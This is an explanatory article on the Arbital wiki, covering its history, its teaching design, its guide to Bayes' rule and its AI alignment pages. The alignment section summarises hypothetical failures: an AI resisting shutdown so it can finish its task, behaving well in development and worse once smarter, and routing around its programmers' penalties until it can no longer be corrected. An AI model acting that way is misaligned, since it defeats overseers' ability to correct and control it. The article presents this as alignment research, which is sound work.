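# Arbital, the wiki for AI alignment concepts: its pages, its failure and its move to LessWrong

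## Arbital from proposal to closure, 2014 to 2018

Arbital was a website whose makers hoped it would explain difficult subjects better than Wikipedia. Alexei Andreev, a programmer, started it in January 2015 from an idea of Eliezer Yudkowsky's, and announced three years later that he was shutting down the company behind it. Yudkowsky is a writer and researcher best known for his work on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that pursue what their makers intend. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group. MIRI (2016) wrote in a strategy update that its primary goal since 2013 had been technical progress on alignment. In 2009 Yudkowsky also founded LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI. Arbital never became the general reference its makers wanted, but it did gather a large body of pages on alignment and mathematics by Yudkowsky, Nate Soares,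 Paul Christiano and others, most of them written between about 2015 and 2017, according to *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence*, which introduces the pages on LessWrong. LessWrong took them over in 2025.

Most of what outsiders know about the company's history comes from Andreev's *Arbital postmortem* (2018). Andreev wrote it from memory and warned that his dates were fuzzy and that a few events might be out of order, though Yudkowsky and two other team members reviewed it. Blog posts and pages from the time mostly agree with him but differ slightly on one point about LessWrong.

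### The pitch and the first year

Yudkowsky brought the idea to Andreev around the summer of 2014. Andreev vaguely understood it as software for mapping knowledge, like a giant mind map without the graphics. He looked into similar projects and found a "huge graveyard" of them. Most had been hobby projects, a few looked serious, and as far as he could tell none had succeeded. He couldn't see what made Yudkowsky's version different, so he said no. Yudkowsky may also have had these failures in mind. According to a comment under the *Arbital postmortem*, he originally called the project Zanaduu, a play on "Xanadu" and "doomed". Xanadu was a hypertext system that its designers had been promising since the 1960s.

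In early January 2015 Andreev was tired of looking for a decent startup idea and went back to this one. He still saw red flags, but he reasoned that Yudkowsky had a good track record and that at worst he would end up with a tool useful only to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky supplied the product vision and the design, and Andreev wrote all the code. Andreev expected to need a few months to reach a minimum viable product, the smallest version that can test whether people want a product, but the date kept slipping. Around April he showed some people what he had, and they told him it seemed interesting, but maybe not for them. He and Yudkowsky disagreed that year about how soon to look for users, and they never really settled it.

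In *Eliezer's vision for Arbital*, Yudkowsky wrote that Wikipedia is good for looking up the population of Melbourne, but that an ordinary reader of its page about Bayes' rule (the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence) will probably not come away understanding the equations. An explanation that suits a programmer is too hard for a high school student, and one that suits the student is painfully slow for a mathematician. A wiki can't easily fix this by adding a version for every kind of reader, because people find wiki pages by searching for the obvious name, and the extra versions would make the site harder to navigate. Arbital was meant to solve this problem first. Yudkowsky's larger ambition was a world where an argument has to happen only once, with all its branches recorded in one place and some indication of who believes what. He admitted that this would need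 entirely new solutions.

### Five problems in order

Andreev understood the whole plan only around the summer of 2015. He described it as five problems that the site would work on roughly in sequence and partly in parallel: explanations, debate, notifications, rating and karma.

For explanations, each page would explain one concept, and the software would assemble a sequence of pages for each reader based on what that reader already knew and preferred. Debate would take place in blogs and in comments on blog and wiki pages, with the discussion of a topic kept in one place and at a high standard. Notifications would alert readers to replies and new articles, and writers to comments and proposed edits. The rating system would have to identify good pages and comments even though some people would try to game it. Andreev thought a good solution might even replace the local business review site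 Yelp. Karma would rate the users themselves, and the team would have to decide what a high score allowed someone to do and whether a score earned in mathematics should count in art.

Later that year Yudkowsky wrote a 55-page document on how Arbital differed from other projects and why the world needed it. Andreev mentioned it in the *Arbital postmortem* mainly to convey the project's size. By then Arbital was accumulating features, including a question-and-answer system and an option for private copies of the site, but it had hardly any users besides Yudkowsky. Before the first launch, Andreev spent about a month simplifying the interface with a designer, Greg Schwartz, who often pushed him to drop features.

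Arbital launched at the end of 2015 as a private beta for MIRI. Andreev was excited because he thought people other than Yudkowsky would finally use it, but many months passed before others at MIRI slowly began to do so.

MIRI's reports from the period contain little information about Arbital. In August 2016 MIRI told supporters that Yudkowsky was splitting his time between research problems and expository writing about alignment theory. MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017) adds that the institute had a large amount of content ready for its "AGI alignment overviews" (AGI is artificial general intelligence) and was starting what would probably be a long edit. Neither report mentions Arbital by name, but some of this writing was quite possibly for the site, where Yudkowsky was writing about alignment at the time.

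### From alignment to mathematics

Eric Rogstad and Stephanie Zolayvar joined Andreev around April 2016. Arbital's 2016 blog post *To math explanations and beyond!* gives the same month and reports that one of them became a co-founder and the other the first engineer.

At about the same time, the founders changed the site's main subject from AI safety to intuitive explanations of mathematics. They had most wanted to explain AI safety, but they reasoned that a site with only AI safety pages, mostly by Yudkowsky, would not be widely used or accepted by general readers, and would certainly not become the next Wikipedia. In effect, they were betting that a reputation for good mathematics would earn the site respect that alignment pages alone could not.

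The August 2016 revision of *Arbital*'s description of itself (Andreev, 2015) advertises "crowdsourced, intuitive math explanations". It promises an eventual expansion into computer science, physics, statistics, economics, health and e-sports, but doesn't mention AI.

To get the mathematics written, the team invited people whose explanations they admired to a writing party, and planned more. Rogstad, Zolayvar and Andreev also ran a Slack channel for contributors, with help from Eric Bruylant. Soares, who was running MIRI at the time, wrote a guide to logarithms. Yudkowsky wrote a guide to Bayes' rule to show what the platform could do, and the team spent a few months adjusting the guide and the features around it.

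Readers liked the Bayes guide, according to a short survey at the end of it. A second blog post, Arbital's *Some men just want to watch the world learn*, reports that 77% of respondents wanted to learn other topics in a similar way, and 90% would definitely or probably send the guide to a friend who wanted to learn the rule. When asked whether they had understood Arbital's core features, 62% said yes and 15% said no. The respondents had all reached the end of a long guide and chosen to fill in the survey, so the results are weak evidence about the readers who gave up.

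At the site's height, about a dozen regular users wrote a few pages every week. Andreev estimated that 50 to 200 people read the site each day, though he said he didn't really remember. Most of them had followed a link to Yudkowsky's older guide to Bayes' theorem, which redirected to Arbital.

Arbital was a for-profit startup, and its founders expected to make a lot of money eventually. In August 2016 it raised $300,000 from about nine investors, most of whom invested because of Yudkowsky and a few because they knew Andreev. For comparison, MIRI took in about $2.3 million that year from donors who expected no return.

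### The turn to discussion

Around the time the money arrived, the three of them concluded that things were not going well. They had relied on Yudkowsky to decide which features to build and how, but he was not in the office every day. They began making those decisions themselves and consulted him only occasionally, on particular points. After about a month of hard deliberation, they also gave up on building a community around mathematics and decided to skip explanations, the first part of the plan, and go straight to debate.

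The new design centred on claims, which were pages that each stated a single proposition. Users voted on a claim by assigning it a probability or marking how far they agreed. The team wanted people to blog on Arbital and create a claim page for each point they discussed. Other writers could then reuse the claim in their own posts, and anyone could see where people agreed and disagreed. The team kept most of the old architecture, rebuilt the home page and interviewed bloggers from the rationalist community, the loose network that had grown up around LessWrong. The bloggers offered what Andreev called "some mild support". He remained fond of one product of those months, a page of predictions from the popular rationalist blog Slate Star Codex.

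According to *A brief history of LessWrong* (Bloom, 2019), activity on LessWrong fell steadily through 2015 and 2016, until some people declared the site dead. In a podcast interview (*Filan Cabinet podcast with Oliver Habryka transcript*), Oliver Habryka, who later rebuilt the site, put much of the blame on its software. The forum ran on an old copy of Reddit's code that gave moderators no way to deal with an angry user who was creating hundreds of fake accounts a day to vote down people he disliked. Late in 2016 Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, a group that taught reasoning skills, wrote a much-discussed post arguing that the decline had left the community without a common place to talk.

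In December 2016, the Arbital team offered to be that place in *Arbital as single conversational locus*, by alexei and Eric B (the user names of Andreev and Bruylant). They described a feature set that amounted to "something like a union between Reddit, Wikipedia, StackExchange, and core Facebook". They had three full-time engineers, enough money for at least a year, and Yudkowsky and Salamon as advisers. They planned to build something valuable, get lots of users, and then find a way to charge for it. For the time being they would admit people a few at a time to a closed beta called Arbital Labs, and they accepted that Arbital could not replace LessWrong until it could support many more users. Still, their best guess was that LessWrong would at some point be archived and Arbital would become "the official replacement", with the timing up to LessWrong's administrators.

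Andreev remembered this a little differently. In the *Arbital postmortem* he conceded that Arbital might have turned into a second LessWrong if the team had kept going, "though that wasn't exactly our intention at the time". The page from December 2016 is better evidence, since he co-wrote it while the question was still open, and it shows that he at least expected the replacement. Instead, Habryka started coding a new LessWrong in 2017, and the forum relaunched late that year on its own software.

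### Arbital 2.0 and the closure

At the beginning of 2017 Andreev burned out. He apologised to the others and spent a month playing video games. When he came back, he no longer believed in the project's direction, but Rogstad and Zolayvar wanted to stay with it. For a while they considered running two projects in parallel. After discussions that Salamon helped mediate, Rogstad and Zolayvar left and Andreev carried on alone.

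In *What's up with Arbital?*, posted on LessWrong, Andreev (2017) wrote that the team had tried to solve intuitive explanations and online debate, "and it didn't work". The existing site would stay up. Yudkowsky was still writing alignment pages there and relied heavily on its features, so MIRI would probably adopt the software for its own use even if the venture failed completely. Andreev was starting on a blogging platform he called Arbital 2.0. Some readers objected to his keeping the name for what looked like a different product. He replied that a platform needs many users before it can improve how they argue, and that he planned to work back towards the original vision once it had them.

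He described Arbital 2.0 as "Tumblr for mathematicians", after the blogging network. He planned to start by offering to host mathematicians' blogs, because he thought no good blogging software had strong support for LaTeX, the standard system for typesetting formulas. Each user could run several channels on separate topics, so that a friend could follow someone's posts on scuba diving without seeing the ones on politics. Most math bloggers also write about other things, and he expected that to spread the channels beyond mathematics. Once the social network was large enough, he would return to the old list, starting with explanations.

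Andreev emailed more than a hundred math bloggers and got a good number of enthusiastic replies. He also replaced nearly all of the old site's technology. Around the summer of 2017, he found that he could hardly work on the project, even though he still believed in the idea. He struggled on and off for the rest of the year and then stopped, when he estimated the software was about 70% finished.

On 30 January 2018 he announced in the *Arbital postmortem* that he was shutting down the company. All the software and intellectual property would go to MIRI, much as he had predicted the year before. He thought the code would likely become open source, since several people, including one of the investors, had asked for that.

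Andreev gave burnout as one reason for not continuing with Arbital 2.0. The other was that the project no longer obviously helped with AI safety. The team had moved to mathematics on the assumption that a site devoted to AI safety would lack credibility, but by 2018 Andreev thought this was no longer true because AI safety and MIRI's research had both become more accepted. He wrote that if he ever worked in this area again, he would "ironically enough" return to the original vision, an explanation site for Yudkowsky and anyone else who wanted to write about AI safety. He qualified this in a parenthesis, saying that the real bottleneck was good content and people who actually read it.

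## How an Arbital page was meant to teach

The explanation site that Andreev said he would return to began with Yudkowsky's complaint that an encyclopedia gives every reader the same page. Wikipedia's editors have sometimes added an easier page, such as "Introduction to general relativity", but Arbital's *learning from Wikipedia* argues that this doesn't scale.

In Arbital's *Solving online explanations*, Yudkowsky wrote that good explanations existed, but in random places on the internet. A reader who met an unfamiliar word in one could only click on it or search for it, and would then face a whole new page with its own unexplained assumptions. The only systematic remedy he knew was a series of college courses, in which each textbook relies on the ones before it. Arbital was an attempt to use software to produce the same ordering for each reader, leaving out what that reader already knew.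 Arbital's *Google Maps for knowledge* promises a single web address for each subject that works for all readers, whatever they already know.

### Pages and requisites

Arbital advised writers to cover one subject per page, in more than a few paragraphs but no more than a few full screens. Writers then linked the page to others, mainly as parents and children or as requisites.

A child page was a critical part of its parent, as a chapter is of a book. In Andreev's *Arbital features* (2015), addition, subtraction, multiplication and division are children of arithmetic. The hierarchy showed the parts of a subject but not what a reader had to know first.

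On Arbital, a requisite was a unit of knowledge, and any page could represent one. For example, if a page on multiplication was for people who could already add, its writer would list the page on addition as a requirement. Writers could also mark a page as teaching a requisite, meaning that someone could learn it by reading the page.

According to Arbital's help page on requirements, writers should add one only if readers almost certainly wouldn't understand the page without it. Mentioning a topic wasn't enough to make it a requirement, since people can enjoy *Moneyball* without knowing anything about the Oakland Athletics. Requirements also let writers leave out the basics, so someone with advanced poker tips could require "Poker rules" instead of explaining them. A reference page could even require itself if it was meant for people who had learned the subject but forgotten some detail.

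The site also tracked requisites for each reader. According to Arbital's help page on requisites, each was "not known", "known" or "wanted", and all started as "not known". Readers could mark a page as understood in a section at the bottom. They also acquired requisites as they worked through a sequence of pages, and usually marked them as "wanted" by answering a questionnaire. The site therefore relied on readers to judge their own understanding, and would skip conditional probability for someone who wrongly thought they knew it.

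### Different versions of the same page

Besides requisites, which prepared a reader for a page, Arbital had lenses, which were alternative versions of a page that appeared as tabs and suited different readers. In Andreev's example, the main page explained derivatives with limits and formal notation, and a lens explained them with tangents and lots of pictures. Lenses could also suit people with a particular background. Arbital's guide to lenses gives the hypothetical example of a page on Android development with a tab for people who already know how to write iPhone apps.

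Lenses could also compete with each other. In another of the guide's examples, a badly written page about the cartoon *Rick and Morty* has 150 likes. A user gives up on editing it and writes a new description as a lens, which gets 200 likes in a week and soon becomes the main version. For smaller improvements, writers were supposed to edit the existing text.

The instructions conflicted on which version of a page should be the main one. The guide to lenses recommends writing the main version for whoever is most likely to visit, which means using plain language for addition and jargon for partially ordered sets. But Arbital's authoring guide states that the main page is always the most technical. The choice mattered to people arriving from a search engine, who would probably see the main version first.

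Summaries covered smaller gaps in a reader's knowledge. A reader who hovered over a link to another Arbital page saw a short summary of it and could often carry on without leaving the current page. *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, an announcement of the later move, explains that the summary was the linked page's first paragraph by default, but writers could supply one or more of their own. The authoring guide recommended such a link over a requisite whenever readers could pick up the gist from the summary. Requisites were for the minimum that people had to learn first, and writers weren't supposed to add one for every concept in a proof.

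Writers could also make a passage conditional on what the reader knew. Andreev's *Author's guide to Arbital* (2016) did this. It pointed users to the basics if they hadn't learned them, and otherwise to guides on explanations, feedback and advanced features. Someone still had to write each variant, since the software only chose which one to show.

### How the software assembled a path

A path was a reading list for one person, and the software built it by working backwards from what that person wanted to learn. Suppose a reader wanted to understand integrals, and their record didn't already mark integrals as known. The software looked for a page that taught integrals and checked what that page required, which might include derivatives. It then did the same for derivatives and their requirements, until it reached things the reader knew. Finally, it flattened the resulting tree of pages into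 a sequence, with each requisite taught before the pages that needed it. If two pages required each other, it broke the circle arbitrarily.

Often more than one page could teach the same requisite. Arbital chose among them using what its help page on paths calls "a somewhat complex scoring function". The inputs included a page's complexity, its popularity and the information its author had entered about it. Other things being equal, Arbital chose the page with fewer requirements.

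The software could pick someone else's page over a writer's own. The help page calls this "technically a feature", because two pages that teach the same requisite should be interchangeable. That is a strong assumption, since a reader who learned Bayes' rule from a picture may not be ready for a page written for people who learned it from a formula. The software could account for this only if writers had created a separate requisite for each kind of understanding. Paths also depended on writers entering the right links. If the pages came out in the wrong order, writers were advised to add more requirements or specify the order by hand.

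### Likes and votes

Readers could like a page, and on some pages they could also vote. A like meant the page was valuable and did its job well. It moved the page up in search results and earned its author karma. A vote recorded whether the reader thought a proposition was true or right. Andreev distinguished probability votes, for pages such as "Vitamin D helps prevent cancer", from approval votes, for pages such as "Countries with unstable currencies should switch to Bitcoin".

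He wanted people to like some pages they disagreed with. He gave the example of a three-screen post arguing that humans don't cause global warming. If it cited various studies and proposed a testable alternative, he thought even readers who rejected the conclusion should like it. He didn't think a two-sentence page about *The Matrix* deserved a like, however much the reader loved the film. In *Arbital likes*, alexei and Eric B tell readers, "DO NOT like a page because you think the claim" it makes is probably true.

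The separation mattered because likes affected search results and could decide which lens became the main page. If people had used likes to show agreement, the software would have promoted pages with popular conclusions, and a careful case for an unpopular view would have been hard to find. Users could see who had liked a page and how each person had voted.

The August 2016 version of *Arbital features* still has a section on votes, but it is inside a comment that ordinary readers couldn't see. One reader, Sonata Green, pointed out that the text on likes referred to a section that didn't seem to exist. A few months later, when the team turned to discussion, votes on claims became the centre of the new design.

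### The guide to Bayes' rule

Yudkowsky's older introduction to the subject, *Bayes’ Theorem*, was a single long essay subtitled "an excruciatingly gentle introduction". Mathematicians had to read the same gentle explanation as everyone else.

Arbital's new guide, *Bayes' rule*, opens with a multiple-choice question about what the reader wants. Each of the four answers records whether the reader wants to learn the rule's different forms and whether they want to learn its implications, and this combination determines their route through the guide.

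| The reader wants | Different forms | Implications | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| A basic understanding | No | No | 3 pages |
| The basics, fast, and reads algebra easily | Yes | No | 1 page |
| The basics and why the rule matters | No | Yes | 8 pages |
| Everything | Yes | Yes | 12 pages |

Only one of these answers concerns mathematical ability, which had a bigger role in the version the authoring guide describes. The main division there was by level, from Math 0 to Math 3. Arbital's guidelines on levels describe Math 0 readers as knowing little beyond basic arithmetic, and advise writers to avoid algebra and "any formula that could look remotely scary".

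A reader who barely remembers algebra would probably choose the three-page route, and one who uses it every day would probably choose the fast page. Both would get the same problem, about an invented illness called Diseasitis. Around 20% of the people in a screening have it. The test is a tongue depressor that turns black for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy. The reader has to work out how likely someone is to be sick if their tongue depressor turns black.

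The first reader starts with Arbital's *Frequency diagrams*, which finds the answer by counting. Out of 100 students, 20 are sick and 80 are healthy. The test is positive for 18 of the sick (90% of 20) and 24 of the healthy (30% of 80). So 18 of the 42 students who test positive are sick, which is 3/7 or about 43%. Many medical students at first find this surprisingly low for a test that catches 90% of cases. It is low because there are four healthy students for every sick one, so 30% of the healthy students is more people than 90% of the sick ones.

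The next page, Yudkowsky's *Waterfall diagrams and relative odds* (2016), replaces the patients with water. Each second, 20 gallons of red water and 80 gallons of blue water flow over a waterfall, and 90% of the red and 30% of the blue reach a pool at the bottom. Doubling both streams or halving both percentages wouldn't change the mixture in the pool, because only the ratios matter. The third page states the general rule that the prior odds times the relative likelihood equal the posterior odds.

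The second reader gets to the ratios almost immediately. Arbital's *High-speed intro to Bayes's rule* starts from the prior odds, the ratio of sick to healthy before the test. These are 20% to 80%, or 1 : 4. The likelihood ratio compares how often the two groups test positive, and 90% to 30% is 3 : 1. Multiplying each side gives the odds after a positive test:

(1 : 4) × (3 : 1) = (3 : 4)

Among people who test positive, there are three sick people for every four healthy ones. The sick are therefore 3 out of every 7, or 43%. Several commenters on the waterfall page got stuck on this conversion, including Steffi Gränert, who worked it out while typing her question.

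The method is just as quick for a negative test. The test is negative for 10% of sick students and 70% of healthy ones, so the likelihood ratio is 1 : 7. The odds of being sick fall to 1 : 28, which is a probability of 1/29, or about 3.4%. The frequency page's count of 2 sick students among 58 negative results gives the same figure.

The fast page also proves the rule. For any two hypotheses H and K and a piece of evidence e:

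P(H)/P(K) × P(e|H)/P(e|K) = P(H and e)/P(K and e) = P(H|e)/P(K|e)

The first step uses the definition of conditional probability, which makes P(H) times P(e|H) equal to the probability that H and e are both true. The second step divides the top and bottom of the fraction by P(e).

The page then extends the method to three hypotheses, using a bathtub full of coins. Half the coins are fair, a third come up heads 25% of the time, and a sixth come up heads 75% of the time, so the prior odds are 3 : 2 : 1. Someone draws a coin and flips heads, tails, heads. Each head multiplies the odds by 2 : 1 : 3 and the tail multiplies them by 2 : 3 : 1. The final odds are 24 : 6 : 9, or 8 : 2 : 3, so the chance that the coin is fair is 8/13, about 62%.

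Some of the wording also depended on the reader's route. The frequency page ended with an introduction to the waterfall method for readers whose path went there next, while other readers saw a link. The waterfall page repeated the whole disease problem for readers who hadn't seen it on the frequency page. Readers who had chosen the wrong speed could switch pages with buttons labelled "Say what?" and "Go faster".

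At least one reader disliked all this. The drossbucket blog post *Examples first* (2017) complains about "tediously clicking through branching pathways" that all turn out to be about Bayes' theorem again. The blogger wanted different styles of explanation more than different levels, and pointed to the mathematician William Thurston's list of very different ways to think about a derivative. Lenses could have provided those styles, as Andreev's example of limits and tangents shows, so the complaint applies more to the Bayes guide than to the design behind it. The guide's three longer routes all start with the same three pages, and even the fast page includes both the frequency diagram and the waterfall.

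### What the team had planned but not built

Yudkowsky called the guide "just a demo". He imagined someone looking up population genetics or a monetary policy proposal and hovering over unfamiliar terms to read their summaries. If that didn't help, they would try the least technical tab, and if they were still lost, they would press a button labelled "Plot a learning path to this concept".

Part of this existed. Arbital's blog post on the guide's reception lists dynamically generated paths among the new features, and the help page on paths describes where the site displayed them. But a button that worked for any concept would also have needed pages on all those subjects, with requisites linked all the way down to what a beginner knows. Even the Bayes guide's requisites were not all correct. A note on Arbital's final page for the guide points out that the page wrongly treats the proof of the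 rule as a requisite. According to the note, the page should require only a technical understanding, and the software should work out that this calls for a proof.

In July 2016 Andreev described an ideal platform that would show equations to readers who were comfortable with notation, skip whatever they already knew, and offer another explanation when the first one failed. Readers would ask questions and get detailed answers instantly, as if from a personal tutor. He added that this platform "doesn't exist yet" and that Arbital was in beta. Writers could already make passages conditional, but he warned in his guide for authors that the feature was under heavy development and might change.

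Arbital had made less progress on its plans beyond explanation. In January 2016, alexei's *fixing online discussion* said the site had a basic comment system but none of the other discussion features the page described. Arbital's *information hub* describes a service that would bring people news on topics they cared about, but only a basic subscription system was in place.

When Yudkowsky introduced the guide, the site also couldn't yet use karma to set users' permissions, so only selected invitees could comment or edit. The team planned what it called a "karma and dominion system", under which proven experts in a field would help settle disputes about that field's pages. Until that system existed, reviewers checked new mathematics pages and edits.

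## The alignment pages and who wrote them

Yudkowsky kept writing about alignment while the company shifted its focus to mathematics and then to discussion. He wrote about 250,000 words on Arbital, most of them on alignment. Soares, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and a few others also contributed.

Most of the alignment pages are concept pages, which each explain one idea so that writers can link to the page instead of explaining the idea again. Arbital arranged them in a hierarchy, which *The tree of AI alignment on Arbital* preserves with a one-line description of each page. A page could have several parents, so some appear more than once. For example, "Unforeseen maximum", described as "When you tell AI to produce world peace and it kills everyone", appears on three branches.

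Yudkowsky outlined many of these topics in *Safety paradigm for advanced agents*, which had more than a hundred headings. Someone, apparently Andreev, commented that such a page shouldn't have to exist, because the hierarchy was supposed to serve that purpose. Yudkowsky replied that readers would often still need introductory pages that explained the hierarchy in English. He said he had written the outline quickly at a research retreat and thought he might start filling it in as Arbital pages.

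### What the pages cover

Some of the pages describe what a very capable AI would be like. The orthogonality thesis is the idea that an agent can be arbitrarily intelligent and still pursue any kind of goal, including filling the universe with paperclips. Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals lead to some of the same subgoals, such as getting more computing power. "You can't get the coffee if you're dead" gives the example of an AI that only wants to fetch coffee. It will fail if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to stop people from doing that. If both ideas are right, intelligence alone won't make an AI kind, and nearly any goal could bring it into conflict with its makers.

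Some objections got pages of their own. Yudkowsky's "Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals" answers a possible objection to the orthogonality thesis, which is that an AI that valued resources for their own sake would always be much better at acquiring them than one that only wanted them for making paperclips. If the objection were right, powerful AIs would tend to have some goals and not others.

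"Epistemic and instrumental efficiency" replaces the vague phrase "smarter than you" with a test. An AI is efficient relative to you if it never makes a mistake you could predict. It may still be wrong about how many people will buy a product, but you can't tell in advance whether its estimate is too high or too low. A companion page uses the test to examine whether corporations are superintelligences.

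Other pages describe failures that Yudkowsky thought people could foresee before anyone built such an AI. In edge instantiation, for example, an AI asked to make people happy might fill the universe with the smallest objects that can be happy. The general worry is that an agent's utility function, the formula it uses to score outcomes, will usually have its maximum at some extreme that humans find bizarre. In a context disaster, an AI behaves nicely during development and much less nicely once it is smarter.

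Goodhart's Curse has a short mathematical core. Let V be the real value of an outcome to us, and let U be the AI's approximation of that value. Then:

U = V + (U − V)

The term in brackets is the error. An AI that searches for the highest U will tend to find outcomes where V is high, but also ones where the error is large and positive. The more outcomes it can search, the bigger the errors it is likely to find. An approximation can therefore be accurate for most outcomes and badly wrong about the one the AI picks. The name combines the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the best-looking option to disappoint, with Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it.

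The pages on solutions often pair a proposal with an obstacle. A corrigible AI lets its designers correct the mistake if they tell it that they installed the wrong values. Under one proposal for achieving this, utility indifference, the designers make the AI indifferent to whether someone presses a button that changes its goals, so it has no motive to protect the button or to press it.

Another proposal is to make the AI uncertain about its own ideal goal. It would then have a reason to let people shut it down, because they know something about that goal that it doesn't. But once the AI has taken in all the available evidence, it has nothing left to learn from them, so it will act on its best estimate of the goal and have no reason to defer. Yudkowsky called this the problem of fully updated deference.

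He also wrote about less ambitious kinds of AI. A task-directed AGI carries out limited jobs for its users. Arbital's standard example is painting cars pink, where the difficulty is getting the AI to paint the cars without turning everything it can reach into pink cars. With mild optimization, the AI would stop when the job was done well enough. A low-impact AI would avoid large side effects of any kind. It would also help if the AI could learn a conservative concept from examples, such as a simple boundary around "burrito" that lets in as few things as possible.

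Limits that make an AI safe can also make it useless. Yudkowsky thought it might be possible to build a system that safely reports whether a theorem has a proof in set theory, but he couldn't see how to use it to save the world. Coherent extrapolated volition, at the opposite extreme, was a proposal for an AI that does what humans would want if they knew what it knew, thought as fast as it did and understood themselves. Its page recommends it only for people who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with a complicated target.

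Other pages cover how to do the research. "AI safety mindset" advises people to look for ways a design could go wrong. "Methodology of unbounded analysis" separates problems people could solve with unlimited computing power from problems they can't even state in those terms. Chess is in the first category, since a big enough computer could search every line of play. Making as much diamond as possible is much harder to specify, because the AI has to keep recognising diamond even if its picture of the world changes as it learns.

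"Methodology of foreseeable difficulties" concerns the practice of arguing about problems that haven't appeared yet. Yudkowsky knew this practice was controversial, and the page let readers vote on whether they approved of it.

### A specimen page: "Nearest unblocked strategy"

*Nearest unblocked strategy* is one of Arbital's pages on foreseeable failures. Like other pages, it had a one-line teaser, which Arbital called "clickbait" and displayed in lists. The teaser was a question about what readers would expect to happen if they patched an agent's preferences to avoid an undesirable solution.

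Suppose an AI thinks X is the best thing to do, and its programmers add a penalty they believe covers everything in X. The next-best option may then be X′, the one most similar to X that doesn't trigger the penalty.

The main example is an AI with the goal of making humans happy. At first it organises files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. This encourages the programmers to give it more computing power, and it starts planning to give humans heroin. The programmers notice in time and add a penalty of 100 units of utility for giving humans heroin, but when the AI gets a little smarter, it plans to give them cocaine instead.

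The programmers then ban every drug on the schedule of prohibited drugs, so the AI considers inventing one that isn't listed. When they ban it from forcibly administering any psychoactive drug, it plans to build a separate machine to do so. When they ban machines, it plans to pay humans instead, and then to run an advertising campaign for voluntary heroin use. They penalise persuasion too, and the AI goes back to the garbage. This seems to work until the AI becomes so capable that nobody can edit it against its will. It then finds that it could alter human brains to produce extreme levels of their own opiates, and look after the twitching bodies.

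The page restates the story in symbols. In round i the AI has a utility function Uᵢ, and the best option it can reach is Xᵢ, which the humans dislike. They add a penalty Pᵢ to get a new function Uᵢ₊₁, and the AI settles on something acceptable. When it later becomes able to consider more options, the new optimum Xᵢ₊₁ is Xᵢ with the smallest change needed to avoid Pᵢ. The penalty lowers heroin's score but not the value placed on the happiness it produces, so anything else that produces the same happiness still scores well.

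Yudkowsky didn't think this would happen to every AI. The page gives three preconditions:

- The AI chooses actions for their consequences, or runs some other search in which a close substitute for X can satisfy the same criterion.
- The domain is too rich for people to be sure that they have described all the substitutes. In tic-tac-toe they could check every square, but nobody can check every chemical.
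- The AI doesn't have an exact definition of what people value in the domain. A chess program doesn't need endless patches, because its programmers can tell it exactly which final positions are wins.

One of the two supporting arguments is that people sometimes do the same thing. When a law bans a profitable strategy, businesses often switch to one that barely complies. The page doesn't name a specific case, and Yudkowsky admitted that humans obeying the law are a poor analogy for mathematical algorithms.

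The other argument explains why "do X, but not in a weird, bad way" sounds like a simple instruction. "Poisonous" is a single word, but the set of molecules it covers is extremely complicated. "Low-value" may be the same sort of word, in which case a handful of examples of bad behaviour won't teach an AI where the boundary lies. This argument is the more important of the two, and it relies on another page, "Complexity of value", for the claim that human values have no simple description.

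The practical advice is to give an AI a deliberately conservative list of permitted strategies, since a list of prohibited ones will always have gaps. Yudkowsky also concluded that a developer whose only incentive is to stop today's system from misbehaving today will add a patch, and that the patch will appear to work.

The best objection is in the comments, from someone addressed in the reply as Paul, evidently Christiano. He largely agreed with the argument but doubted its importance. He thought a system that maximises X with an improvised penalty for bad solutions "looks totally doomed", so reasonable researchers won't build one. He read the page as an argument against a whole approach to AI, and suspected that researchers who dismissed the problem often did so because they expected to build something else.

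Yudkowsky, who evidently wrote the reply, tried to identify the underlying disagreement. He thought that the advanced AIs that mattered would choose actions for their consequences or maximise something over a rich set of options. He guessed that Christiano didn't think so, because Christiano was working on agents that do what their overseers would approve of. Yudkowsky bet that these agents would also turn out to maximise something once someone worked out the details. He promised to edit the page to state which kinds of AI have the problem, and the page's preconditions now state this.

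According to LessWrong's edit history, an earlier version of the page called the problem "Nearest Unblocked Neighbor" and explained it with a "neutral genie", which obeys the literal definitions of words and neither loves nor hates anyone. Yudkowsky also removed a remark that programmers clever enough to survive the story wouldn't be stupid enough to tell an AI to maximise happiness, which resembles Christiano's objection. The current version only advises against relying on survival.

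A paper on the same idea would have had to explain complexity of value, rich domains and corrigibility first, or assume that its readers knew them. The page could link to them, and other pages could build on it in turn. LessWrong's history of "Patch resistance" shows Yudkowsky using the idea as an example of a problem that comes back somewhere else after every simple fix. A blog post can contain links too, but it usually stays as first published and later readers have to find the corrections in the comments, whereas the correction to this page went into its text.

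On the other hand, a paper would probably have had to supply more evidence. "Nearest unblocked strategy" reports no experiments and cites no research on how firms respond to regulation. It states a hypothesis clearly and lays out its assumptions so that people can challenge them.

### Counting the authors

Readers can estimate how much of the work was Yudkowsky's from an archive of the site. *Arbital scrape v2* announced the archive on LessWrong, explaining that Arbital itself had become unusably slow and hard to search. The archive includes several indexes that give a person's name after each page title.

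In Arbital's index by editor, the name after each page's title is most likely that of the person who created the page. It can't be the editor the page is listed under, because the same page appears under several editors and the name stays the same. The archive records a page's creator separately from its last editor and its full list of editors. The creator didn't necessarily write the text. For example, the index gives Bruylant's name for *Eliezer's vision for Arbital*, although Yudkowsky wrote the text.

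The table is a count of pages in roughly the first five-sixths of this index, with duplicates removed.

| Creator | Alignment pages | Mathematics pages |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 77 | about 50 |
| Nate Soares | 1 | about 60 |
| Patrick Stevens | 0 | about 35 |
| Jaime Sevilla Molina | 0 | about 25 |

Another 24 people created at least one mathematics page, but nobody else created an alignment page. Soares's only alignment page is "Corrigibility". The boundary between the subjects is a matter of judgement. Sevilla Molina's page on the "Löbstacle", a logical problem for AIs that reason about other AIs, could count as alignment, but reclassifying a page or two wouldn't change the overall pattern.

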